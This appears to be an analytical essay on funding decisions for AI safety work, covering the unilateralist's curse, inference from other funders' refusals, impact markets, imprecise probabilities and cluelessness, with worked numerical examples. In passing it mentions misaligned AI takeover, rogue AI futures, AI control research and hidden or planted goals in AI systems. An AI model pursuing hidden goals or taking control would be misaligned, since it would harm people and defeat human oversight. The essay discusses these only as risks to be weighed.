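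Weakening a policy may not help either. Toner thought that SB 53, a Californian AI bill, had less potential to go wrong than its predecessor, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but also less potential to do good. As with alignment research, halving both the benefit and the harm of the concentrating policy would not change its break-even point, so everyone who objected to the original would have reason to object to the weaker version too.

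Reducing the harm without losing the benefit would be more useful. Toner wants people who favour concentration to work out in advance what would limit the developers' power and how to spread that power again afterwards. If such a plan halved the added risk and left the benefit unchanged, the policy would break even at 5% instead of 10%, and its average gain would rise from 1.5 to 2 points. Belrose, whose estimate is 1%, would still expect the policy to do harm.

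Wiblin thinks most technical research avoids the trade-off. For example, a method for finding hidden goals in an AI system could detect both goals that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty that someone planted to seize power. But detecting a secret loyalty helps only if the people running the test didn't plant it.

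## A grant that other funders have turned down

A funder who is unsure about a policy can average several experts' opinions. But if several funders can each pay for a project on their own, the most optimistic one decides whether it goes ahead, whatever their average opinion is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, and each relies on her own judgement, the group will carry out harmful projects too often, even if everyone means well. One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, and in 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

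Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. Armstrong notes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) that the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. The optimizer's curse arises when one funder compares many projects, and the unilateralist's curse arises when many funders judge the same project.

Bostrom and colleagues model each estimate as the project's true value plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

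### Who can approve a project

Suppose 70% of proposed projects are worth +1 and 30% are worth −1, and funders' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A funder who backs every project she rates above zero will approve 69% of the good ones and 31% of the harmful ones. About 16% of the projects she funds will then be harmful, compared with 30% of proposals.

If five such funders judge each proposal independently and any one of them can fund it, a harmful project goes unfunded only when all five rate it below zero, which happens 16% of the time. The other 84% of harmful projects go ahead, and about 27% of all funded projects are harmful. With harms and benefits equally large (r = 1), the discount factor for a funded project falls from 0.68 to 0.47, although the proposals are the same and each funder is as accurate as before.

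The share of past projects that did harm would therefore depend partly on who could approve them. If a funder found that 16% of past projects were harmful and used that as the base rate for new proposals, she would be too optimistic, because 30% of the proposals she receives in this example are harmful.

The five funders still do slightly more good in total than one funder, at 0.45 units per proposal compared with 0.39. They miss almost none of the good projects, while the single funder turns down 31% of them. But if harmful projects did more damage without looking any worse to funders, the five would do less good than one once harms were more than about 1.3 times as large as benefits. Above about 2.8 times, the five would do harm on balance.

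### What to infer from a refusal

If others could have funded a project, a funder's money makes a difference only when none of them wanted to. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2026) advises new grantmakers to count this against the project if the other funders might know something the new grantmakers don't.

In the example, if a funder rates a project above zero and knows nothing about other funders' views, the chance that it is harmful is 16%. One refusal by an equally accurate, independent funder cancels her approval and takes the chance back to 30%. Two refusals raise it to 49%, three to 68% and four to 83%. With r at 1, she should therefore turn the project down after the third refusal. If harms are twice as large as benefits and no easier to spot, the break-even chance of harm is 33%, so two refusals are enough. Her own estimate could outweigh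 four refusals only if it were above about 4.8, even though no project is really worth more than 1.

She can usually learn less from real refusals. If the four funders all relied on the same evaluation, their refusals count as one, and the chance of harm is 30%. This could easily happen in AI safety. In a call for AI governance proposals, Coefficient Giving said that more than 20 other philanthropists were interested in hearing about grants it recommends. If none of them funds a project, that may reflect a single judgement by Coefficient Giving.

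Some funders also refuse for reasons unrelated to a project's merits, such as an empty budget or a narrow remit. Suppose each of the four has a 50% chance of refusing for such a reason, whatever she thinks of the project. Four refusals then raise the chance of harm from 16% to 35%, rather than to 83%. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small AI safety grants before it closed in 2026, had such limits. In *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, writes that many of the grants he was most excited about created legal risk for the organisation that hosted the fund, and that over time he adjusted what he was willing to consider. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* also describes grants to people whom philanthropic funds find hard to support.

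Even a refusal on the merits may be weak evidence of harm. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) says that the LTFF mostly rejected projects because the expected results did not justify the cost. Perhaps the most common reason among the cases Linch describes was an applicant's mediocre earlier work. A refusal for that reason should lower a funder's estimate of G, the benefit if the project helps, but not raise its estimate of q, the chance that the project harms. Other cases are more worrying. One application used safety buzzwords to describe work that the fund's managers could not distinguish from ordinary research into making AI more capable. In another, the managers found serious problems with the applicant's integrity.

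Funders can also be too cautious. Linch had concerns about one applicant's history and began to investigate, but another funder paid for the project first, apparently without the same checks. Linch later became reasonably sure that none of the concerns had come true.

A grantmaker could ask the other funders why they refused. Linch says they may not answer publicly because their assessments can contain private information, explanations take time, and applicants may stay away if they expect criticism. When a commenter suggested a private channel for grantmakers, Linch said one was being developed. Another commenter objected that funders would share subjective verdicts when they should be making independent decisions.

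That objection seems right about sharing verdicts but not about sharing facts. If one funder tells four others to reject a project and they obey, the group has only one opinion. But each of them can judge the project better if she tells them that the applicant faked data. Linch makes a similar distinction and would share a judgement of work that the other funder could not see, but not of published research in a field that the other funder knows well.

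### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group become less willing to act alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. Members can start by sharing evidence and arguments, but they may still disagree afterwards, and sharing may be unwise if the information is dangerous.

People who cannot communicate can instead set a higher bar for acting. A rational bidder at an auction allows for the winner's curse by bidding less than her own estimate. Similarly, each funder can ask what a project would be worth if hers were the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar when the average project is worth zero and both true values and errors have a standard deviation of 1. The bar is 0.54 if two people can act and 1 if four can.

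The third approach is to let the group decide. Members can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, because height has nothing to do with optimism. Members can still think the group is wrong, as long as they comply.

The table compares several rules for the five funders in the example, with r at 1.

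| Who must approve | Good projects funded | Harmful projects funded | Harmful share of funded projects | Average value per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single funder | 69% | 31% | 16% | 0.39 |
| Any one of five | 99.7% | 84% | 27% | 0.45 |
| Any one of five, with an estimate above 1.5 | 92% | 43% | 17% | 0.52 |
| Any two of five | 97% | 49% | 18% | 0.53 |
| At least three of five | 83% | 17% | 8% | 0.53 |
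| All five | 16% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.11 |

In this case, requiring a second funder to agree gains as much as requiring a majority vote, and it blocks far fewer good projects. A majority vote does better if harms exceed benefits by more than a small amount.

Requiring unanimity gives every funder a veto, so the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. In the example, vetoes stop almost every harmful project, but they also stop 84% of the good ones. Requiring unanimity beats a majority vote only if harms are about nine times as large as benefits and no easier to spot. Any rule that requires agreement favours the status quo, which is a poor default if the blocked projects would have prevented a catastrophe.

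History is also a problem for the principle, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes the admission that past experience does not clearly support conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that the group entitled to vote might be wider than those able to act. Earlier societies may also have been so deferential, they say, that a bias towards acting alone helped to correct this. A funder who accepts this reply can still doubt that the principle suits her own field, because its members may already be too cautious.

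### Rewards that ignore harm

So far, everyone who approves a project has counted its harms as a loss, but under some funding schemes they don't have to. Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022) describes one such scheme, the impact market, in which investors fund a charitable project at the start in return for a share of any later profits. If the project succeeds, a large foundation or another funder pays for the good it did.

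*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) warns that investors in an impact market profit if a project succeeds but lose nothing extra if it does harm. A certificate entitles its owner to a share of the reward, and is worth nothing whether the project achieves nothing or causes a disaster.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and its certificates will sell for $1 million if it does good. An investor who cares only about money should back it if its chance of doing good is above 10%. The project that four funders refused in the example has a 17% chance, so its certificates are worth about $170,000 on average. An investor who judged proposals as accurately as one of the funders would reject only those with an estimate below about −6. She would fund over 99% of the harmful projects, and 30% of her portfolio would be harmful, the same share as among all proposals.

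According to the same warning, a certificate's price depends on the most generous future buyer. Careful buyers can refuse to reward a reckless project, but they can't stop someone else from rewarding it. Traditional funding has the same weakness, since a project needs only one willing funder, but impact markets add uncertainty about how each project will turn out.

One proposed safeguard is for buyers to pay no more than a project seemed worth before it began. Critics replied that some buyers would ignore the rule and others would struggle to judge a risky project fairly after it had succeeded. The Impact Markets team, which had already launched a small marketplace, answered that anyone with money and a large Twitter following could already reward risky work. It pointed out that long-running prize contests carry the same risk and do not routinely cause catastrophes. The team also said it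 could delete certificates or close the marketplace at any time. The comparison with prizes shows that the incentive is not new, but it is less reassuring for projects in AI or virology, where one rare failure could outweigh many successes.

A commenter suggested making participants put up money they would lose if the project did harm. In the example above, the deposit would have to be $800,000 for investors to reject every project with less than an even chance of doing good. Few small teams could afford that, and it would still be far too little to cover a catastrophe. Others proposed compulsory insurance. Insurers would then judge the risk in advance, but somebody would still have to decide how much harm a project had done. Short selling, or betting that a certificate's price will fall, would not help, because $100,000 is a fair price for a certificate with a 10% chance of being worth $1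 million, however harmful the project is.

### How AI safety funders screen for harm

According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out grants that are sufficiently likely to have large downsides. It worries most about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. One manager scores each application from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund approves the application if the average passes a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

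Averaging the scores prevents one enthusiast from approving a grant alone, but it can hide a warning. Scores of 5, 5 and −2 average 2.7, which may be enough for a grant. The lowest possible score is −5, so a manager who fears a disaster a hundred times worse than a typical success can't express that in the average and would have to rely on the separate screen. A refusal by this fund is also weak evidence that a project is harmful, because the threshold is so high that a project with an average score of +2 would not get a grant.

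In a call for forecasting proposals, Coefficient Giving says it has seriously considered the risk that forecasting tools might inadvertently accelerate AI capabilities. The Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched in 2026 as the LTFF closed, puts more emphasis on tolerating failure. In its launch announcement, the fund says it expects most grants to achieve little or nothing and a few to do enough good to make up for the rest, but it does not discuss grants that do harm.

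How much this matters depends on the loss ratio. A commenter on Linch's post warned that a grant, unlike an investment in a start-up, can do much worse than lose the money. A grantmaker at the funding platform Manifund replied by imagining 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing. Four fifths of the projects with any effect are harmful, but the total is +600, so a funder who backs everything does good overall. If instead two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, the total is −1,000. His intuition was that the first case is closer to the truth.

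Some funders now share their evaluations. In its 2023 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had its recommenders discuss and revise their evaluations before funders made final adjustments. *Lightcone Commons*, a 2026 platform that uses a version of the same process, lets each funder pay for what she values most and splits the cost when several want the same project. Funders can see more opinions this way, but a funder who disagrees with all the others can still pay for a project herself.

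## Anthony DiGiovanni's test of whether AI risk work is robustly good

Funders who share their evaluations can still all overlook the same consequence. Anthony DiGiovanni thinks this problem undermines the case for AI risk work, and for any other attempt to improve the world as a whole. His argument concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing good for everyone equally, wherever and whenever they live. An impartial altruist has to count a project's effects on the entire future, and DiGiovanni believes people understand those effects too poorly to rank one action above another. He made the argument in a series of Effective Altruism Forum posts. The third, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), tests it on a type of AI safety research.

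### Simple and complex cluelessness

Ordinary uncertainty about the future is not enough to support this conclusion. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explained why in "Cluelessness" (2016). Helping someone across the road may hold up a driver, who then conceives at a slightly different moment and has a different child than they otherwise would have. Over the centuries, the delay changes who exists. One of those people could be a tyrant, but refusing to help is just as likely to produce one. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. The unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, so the helper can ignore them.

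Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be systematically better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. For example, aid that saves children's lives may change the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations. AI safety projects are complex cases too, since there are plausible ways they could help and plausible ways they could backfire.

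Suppose a project's foreseeable effects are worth 1 unit, and its unforeseeable effects will either add or subtract 1,000 units. If the gain and the loss are equally likely, the project's expected value is still 1 unit. But if the chance of the loss could be anywhere from 49% to 51%, the expected value could be from −19 to 21 units.

The philosopher William MacAskill treats the effects of changing who is born as cancelling out. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, objects to treating every consequence that nobody has thought of the same way, because not knowing whether those consequences are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Discovering one of them should also change what someone expects from the rest, but it is unclear in which direction or by how much.

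### A range instead of a single expected value

DiGiovanni calls the problem unawareness. People have never thought of some possible consequences and can describe others only in broad terms, such as "misaligned AI takes over". He therefore replaces expected value with *unawareness-inclusive expected value*.

To calculate it, an analyst lists the possibilities she can think of and adds a catch-all for everything else. She then imagines more specific versions of each possibility. For example, a misaligned AI that takes over might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the space it could settle. She gives each version a single value but considers several ways of assigning probabilities to them. One assignment might give the paperclip future a probability of 80%, and another might give it 20%. If the paperclip future is worth 0 and the other is worth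 0.5, a takeover is worth 0.1 under the first assignment and 0.4 under the second, and the analyst reports the whole range.

A set of probabilities like this is called an *imprecise probability*, and the admissible probabilities in it are those that the evidence does not rule out. In DiGiovanni's account, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every admissible probability. He rejects averaging over the set because the weights would be as arbitrary as the single estimate he wants to avoid.

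He gives two reasons to expect wide ranges. The first is that the possibilities people think of are a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may notice mostly the ways an action could help, and what else occurs to her depends on her interests and the people she talks to. In his example, someone campaigning for the welfare of AI systems might discover that human sympathy for AI could help a misaligned system take over. It is unclear whether this should make her more pessimistic about the consequences she hasn't discovered, or by how much.

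Second, dividing the future into finer categories soon stops helping. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the public sympathises with AI systems, produce 1,024 categories, and the analyst would still have to weigh good and bad effects within each one.

### The AI control case study

DiGiovanni's case study is research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful goals. He assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four states, and that the research matters only by changing the probability of each. In the first three, a civilisation settles space with values fixed by rogue AI systems, relatively benevolent humans or relatively malevolent humans, respectively. The fourth covers everything else.

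| Future | Change in probability (percentage points) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

Control research might raise the risk from rogue AI if it speeds up AI progress, makes companies complacent or draws people away from better work. It might also affect a race that ends in a war with new weapons, which falls under "everything else". The values overlap because DiGiovanni isn't sure that humans would use space better than AI systems would. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilisations might, and the results of that are also hard to value.

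The research's value is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that future. In his first calculation, it cuts the chance of a rogue AI future by 2 points. The chance of a benevolent human future rises by 1 point, that of a malevolent one by 0.1 and that of everything else by 0.9. If these futures are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0 respectively, the research is worth

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.0058.

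If the benevolent human future is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122. DiGiovanni repeats the exercise with two more pairs of assumptions, all within his ranges.

| What differs within the pair | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| A benevolent human future is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers or raises the chance of a rogue AI future by half a point | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
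| The probability taken from rogue AI all goes to benevolent humans, or mostly to everything else | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The first pair tests what he calls outcome robustness, whether the project's intended change would be good. The other two test implementation robustness, whether the project would bring about that change without doing more harm elsewhere. A project may pass one test and fail the other. He concludes that nobody can say whether doing control research is better than not doing it.

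DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are "pulled out of thin air", and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The case study therefore shows only that the sign is undetermined if the ranges are this wide, not that they are. For simplicity, he also combines any value with any set of probabilities, so some combinations may be ones that nobody would believe, as with experts' estimates of an AI policy.

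The failures also depend on different judgements. In the worse case of the first pair, a future run by rogue AI is worth 0.7, more than three times as much as one run by benevolent humans. If the rogue AI future were worth less than 0.09, the research would do good even then. A funder who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably reject the 0.7 figure. She would find it harder to dismiss the other two failures, which occur even though a rogue AI future is worth much less than a benevolent human one.

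### Four robustness requirements

The same problem arises with the discount factor. Suppose a project's harms and benefits are equally large, and its chance of doing harm, q, is between 30% and 60%. The factor is then between 0.4 and −0.2. If the loss ratio r could also be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the range widens to between 0.55 and −0.8.

The table compares this project, A, with four others. For each, the funder has a range for q, a best guess in the middle of it and a fixed loss ratio. Values are multiples of the benefit when the project helps, and every harm from a given project is the same size. She could apply any of four requirements:

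- The expected value is positive on her best guess.
- Her best guess of q is below a fixed threshold, here 40%.
- The expected value is positive on every admissible probability.
- The worst outcome is acceptable, here a loss of at most 5 units.

| Project | q (best guess) | r | Expected value (best guess) | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original example | 30–60% (45%) | 1 | −0.20 to 0.40 (0.10) | Threshold, every probability |
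| B: security engineering | 10–20% (15%) | 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 (0.70) | None |
| C: long shot with a small side effect | 75–85% (80%) | 0.05 | 0.11 to 0.21 (0.16) | Threshold |
| D: small chance of a disaster | 1–3% (2%) | 20 | 0.37 to 0.79 (0.58) | Worst case |
| E: harm larger than benefit | 20–40% (30%) | 3 | −0.60 to 0.20 (−0.20) | Best guess, every probability |

The best-guess requirement doesn't depend on how wide the range is, so A would still pass if its chance of harm could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the harm. It therefore blocks C, which would do little harm if it went wrong, but allows E, which has a negative expected value on the best guess.

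Requiring a positive value on every probability avoids both mistakes, but makes the top of the range decisive. A fails because q might be 60%, and would pass if the funder lowered that figure to 49% and changed nothing else. In general, a project passes if the highest admissible q is below the break-even point, 1/(1 + r). The worst-case requirement uses no probabilities at all. D fails it and would still fail if the disaster were a thousand times less likely. A funder who accepted no possible loss would have to reject all five projects. (Rethink Priorities' risk-averse weightings are less extreme, since they give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring their probability.)

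### Why failing the test does not forbid a project

A fails DiGiovanni's test of being better than doing nothing, but doing nothing also fails to be better than A, because A is worth 0.4 if q is 30%. He considers the two options incomparable. His criterion resembles maximality, a rule for imprecise probabilities that permits any option unless another is better under every admissible probability. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best under at least one admissible probability. If the funder has no other options, both rules allow her either to support A or to refuse.

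Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If A were as good as doing nothing, a bonus of 0.05 units would make it better. But the bonus only moves the range to between −0.15 and 0.45, so the options remain incomparable. Only a bonus of more than 0.2 would make A better than doing nothing.

By the same reasoning, a funder shouldn't always prefer projects that pass the test. C is better than doing nothing under every probability, but it isn't better than A, which could be worth almost twice as much as C's best result. DiGiovanni also says that a robustly positive project need not be preferable to one whose sign is undetermined.

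He also shows that a project can stop being robustly positive if it displaces one that was never robust. Suppose C hires the only team that could have carried out A. If A's chance of harm is 30%, the world loses 0.4 units from A and gains at most 0.21 from C. C then does harm on balance, so it fails the test too.

Some rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid A. Under one of them, the funder must choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Doing nothing is worth 0 and A's expected value could be as low as −0.2, so the funder has to refuse A. This assumes that the value of doing nothing is known.

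### Doing nothing is uncertain too

Doing nothing also has consequences that nobody can list. If a funder turns down a safety project, AI development continues without it, and her money goes somewhere else. Saving the money isn't neutral either. One participant in the discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, about the philosopher's paper applying the maximality rule to charity, pointed out that savings give more power to future decision makers, who may use it badly.

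In the example above, doing nothing was worth 0 only because the calculation measured everything else against it. Suppose that people who think A has a 30% chance of harm also expect a bleak future without A, while people who think the chance is 60% are more hopeful about that future.

| | q = 30% | q = 60% | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world without A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The world with A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
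| Difference made by A | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A cautious funder will refuse to fund A if she looks at the difference it makes, because it might make things worse by 0.2 units. She will fund A if she looks at the state of the world, because A raises the lowest value from 0 to 0.4. Maximality permits both funding and refusing in either case.

DiGiovanni says he is not giving inaction a special status. *The Learning Trap*, a 2026 critique of his argument, responds that if he only declines to rank the options, his argument permits any project that no alternative beats under every probability assignment, which includes most AI safety work. If he instead recommends inaction as the default, it argues, he breaks his own rule, because the consequences of inaction are no better understood. The objection is correct as far as it goes, but DiGiovanni only declines to rank the options. His argument therefore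 removes one reason for funding AI safety without supplying a reason against it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further and argues that doing nothing can be the wrong choice. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, his essay won a 76-entry competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Suppose a funder could also back project H, which does well when A does badly. H is worth −0.2 if A's chance of harm is 30% and 0.4 if it is 60%, rising steadily in between. A coin flip between A and H is worth 0.1 at every probability in that range, so it always beats doing nothing, though neither project alone does so across the whole range. Thornley proposes ruling out options that aren't best at any of these probabilities, and choosing one that is uniquely best at one or more of them.

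Jesse Clifton, who judged the essays with Mogensen and DiGiovanni himself, found the argument interesting but thought such an option had very weak support, since it might look terrible on other probabilities. In the example, Thornley's rule favours choosing A or H outright. Splitting the money equally seems at least as sensible, and would bring 0.1 units on every probability if half the money does half as much. The three judges reported that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds.

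### Defences of a single best guess

Many critics think a funder shouldn't stop at a range. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues that people who have to choose must eventually turn their uncertainty into a decision. DiGiovanni accepts that they must choose, but denies that this gives them an impartial reason to choose one option over another. They could decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* discusses the suggestion that people may as well assume the argument is wrong, because it gives them no guidance if it is right. DiGiovanni similarly replies that if other values still give guidance, a person who makes this assumption may be ignoring them in favour of a judgement she can't justify.

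Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman defend precise probabilities on the practical grounds that people who use them make better decisions. Lewis points to forecasters who do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and expects similar thinking to produce useful guesses about which actions are best. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has checked such guesses against an action's total consequences. He also thinks measuring better decisions by average results is circular, because someone has to decide which past decisions to average over and how to weight them.

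Lewis's argument is stronger for questions that resolve within a few years. Forecasters can check whether a safety technique led companies to release models earlier, and learn from their mistakes, but they can't do this for AI's effects on space settlement. So a best guess of q is easier to defend for the next 20 to 50 years, the period over which Wiblin thought 60/40 odds were fair for some work, than for the whole future.

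Other critics say that DiGiovanni's reasoning would rule out too much. In a 2019 comment on Mogensen's paper, Halstead argued that similar doubts would apply to self-interested choices, yet he still would not walk into the road outside his hotel without looking. DiGiovanni answers that people understand traffic well and have long experience of it, so their range of estimates is narrow enough to settle that choice. The dispute is therefore about how much uncertainty makes a choice impossible to judge. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler suggests looking for that point by starting with an idealised choice about a certain catastrophe, then adding uncertainty and risks of backfiring one at a time. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that a question can be very hard without being hopeless, and that it is too early to conclude that no amount of investigation would help.

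In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill thought that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI risk work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimated how easily such work can backfire. For a project like A, the dispute is about whether the highest admissible chance of harm is above 50%.

A more technical objection is that a person who treats options as incomparable can make choices that are certain to lose value. Suppose a funder has an offer to support A with a bonus of 0.05 units. She may give it up and do nothing, since neither option is better, and then accept A without the bonus for the same reason. Maximality permits both steps, but on every probability she ends up 0.05 units worse off than if she had kept the first offer. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes she should judge each choice without regard to earlier ones. She can avoid the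 loss by refusing to take A back on worse terms.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, keeps the range but lets it support one option more strongly than another. He objects that under maximality, one probability that favors the other option can turn a clear preference into no preference, although nobody knows exactly where the range ends. One of his suggestions is to divide the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. A's range has a midpoint of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.3, so A beats doing nothing to a degree of one third. At a degree of 1 or more, the ranges share at most one point.

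DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can identify the ends of the range well enough to use this method. If q could be as high as 75%, A's midpoint would fall to −0.05 and the recommendation would reverse. Clifton points out that adding the same background consequences to two options can change which one has the higher midpoint. Vinding accepts this point and gives an example with four admissible probabilities.

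| Option | Values on the four probabilities | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Second option | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| First option plus background | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| Second option plus background | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The background adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both options, so the difference between them on each probability stays the same. Vinding thinks the reversal may be acceptable, because a comparison of total outcomes can depend on the background. But the reversal is awkward for a funder, because events her decision can't affect would determine which project she supports.

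### Robust satisficing

Mogensen and David Thorstad examined another approach in "Tough enough?" (2022). Analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere often work on policy problems, such as planning a region's water supply, where they can't agree on probabilities. They simulate each plan under many possible conditions and look for one that does acceptably well in a wide range of them, even if another plan would do better if their best guess were right. Mogensen and Thorstad call this norm robust satisficing.

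Suppose a funder considers an expected value of zero acceptable. A meets this standard whenever q is 50% or less, which covers two thirds of the range from 30% to 60%. She can fund A if she requires it to meet the standard in most of the range, but not if she requires it to do so in the whole range, as A also failed DiGiovanni's test. If she accepts a loss of 0.2 units, A is acceptable across the whole range.

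The two-thirds figure also depends on counting each percentage point equally. If she counts equal steps in the odds of harm instead, the odds run from 0.43 to 1.5, and A is acceptable in 53% of that range. Choosing how to count the conditions is very close to assigning them probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad discuss this difficulty, and also ask why someone who values robustness should settle for an acceptable option when a better one might be available.

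In an earlier paper, from 2020, they argued that simple rules of thumb can be reasonable for people who can't foresee the long-term results of everyday decisions. DiGiovanni objects that an action doesn't have better consequences just because a rule recommends it. Someone has to explain why the rule would tend to pick actions with good consequences over the whole future. This objection is less damaging to a water authority, which can compare its simulations with decades of rainfall, than to a funder simulating the arrival of advanced AI.

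### Setting aside the consequences nobody can judge

A donor who knows that malaria nets save children but can't judge the nets' effect on later centuries might base her decision on the children alone. In 2025, Kollin and colleagues developed this idea into a theory called bracketing, under which people should set aside the consequences they are clueless about. The difficulty is deciding which consequences to group together first. The next table shows a project's effect on three people under two admissible views.

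| Person | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Ben | +5 | −3 |
| Carla | −3 | +5 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

In bottom-up bracketing, the funder considers each person separately. She can't tell whether the project helps Ben or Carla, so she sets both aside. Ann certainly loses, so the funder should refuse to fund the project. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest group for which the result is clear. The three together gain 1 unit on either view, so she should fund it.

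Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up version, but an essay that shared second place in the 2026 competition defended it. The essay argued that altruistic reasons come from individual people, so a group total shouldn't override the only person with a clear complaint. Aldred and Tremlett report that this argument made DiGiovanni more favourable to the bottom-up version, though he would rather count moments in people's lives than whole people.

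Mogensen was less convinced, because the result can depend on how one identifies people. Suppose a project is sure to make one future person worse off, but nobody knows which. No named individual is certain to lose, but "whoever would have been best off without the project" may be. Whether a funder has a clear complaint to consider then depends on whether they accept that description as a way of identifying a person.

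DiGiovanni also doubts that bracketing would give much guidance. Donating to buy malaria nets is probably good for some people in the distant future and bad for others. If some of them clearly have a complaint against donating and others against not donating, the donor can't set these people aside, and she still doesn't know which complaints outweigh the others.

If bracketing does work, DiGiovanni thinks it arguably favours causes that help people soon. This wouldn't necessarily exclude AI safety, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. Suppose a funder can set aside all effects after the next 50 years, and a project's chance of doing harm within that period is between 35% and 45%. With r at 1, the discount factor is between 0.1 and 0.3, so she has a reason to fund the project. If the chance of harm in that period is still 30% to 60%, she may have to set aside the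 project's effects on people alive today as well.

DiGiovanni's own proposal, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), applies the idea to moral views instead of consequences. Under his proposal, if impartial altruism can't rank two actions, a person should set it aside and follow whichever of her other values can. A funder who takes this advice might still support AI safety research, for example because she feels a duty to protect her children or her country.

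## Company governance that is hard to undo, and safety measures that can be tried first

A funder who can't tell whether a measure would do more good than harm may be able to try it before committing to it. Karnofsky has moved towards this approach. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that about five years earlier he had been keen on unusual governance structures that would let an AI company put safety ahead of profit. Few other ideas had seemed likely to last and to do more good than harm, and he liked governance partly because it is hard to undo. By 2025 he saw such structures as a big risk, because they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He now prefers to try out measures that reduce risk, see how they work, and make them practical and cheap.

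### Option value

A governance structure that nobody can undo makes mistakes permanent as well as good decisions. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to account for this. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and people will later learn more about its costs and benefits.

Suppose that developing a valley will turn out to be worth either 10 units more than preserving it or 8 units less, with equal probability. Developing it now is worth 1 unit on average. If people will know the answer next year, they can wait and develop the valley only if that turns out to be better, which is worth 5 units on average. The extra 4 units are the *option value* of leaving the choice open, and they do not depend on any dislike of risk. People who consider only average outcomes, and ignore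 what they will learn later, choose the irreversible option too often, which Henry called the irreversibility effect.

Waiting has option value only if new information arrives in the meantime. Option value can count for or against a safety measure, because a permanent rule for an AI company is hard to undo, but so is the release of a dangerous AI system.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a permanent safety measure will be worth either 10 units or −10. Before adopting it, a funder can pay 1 unit for a test that is right 80% of the time. If q, the chance of harm, is 40%, adopting the measure now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If she tests it first and adopts it only after a favourable result, she has a 48% chance of adopting a good measure and an 8% chance of adopting a harmful one. The expected value is then 4 units, or 3 after she pays for the test.

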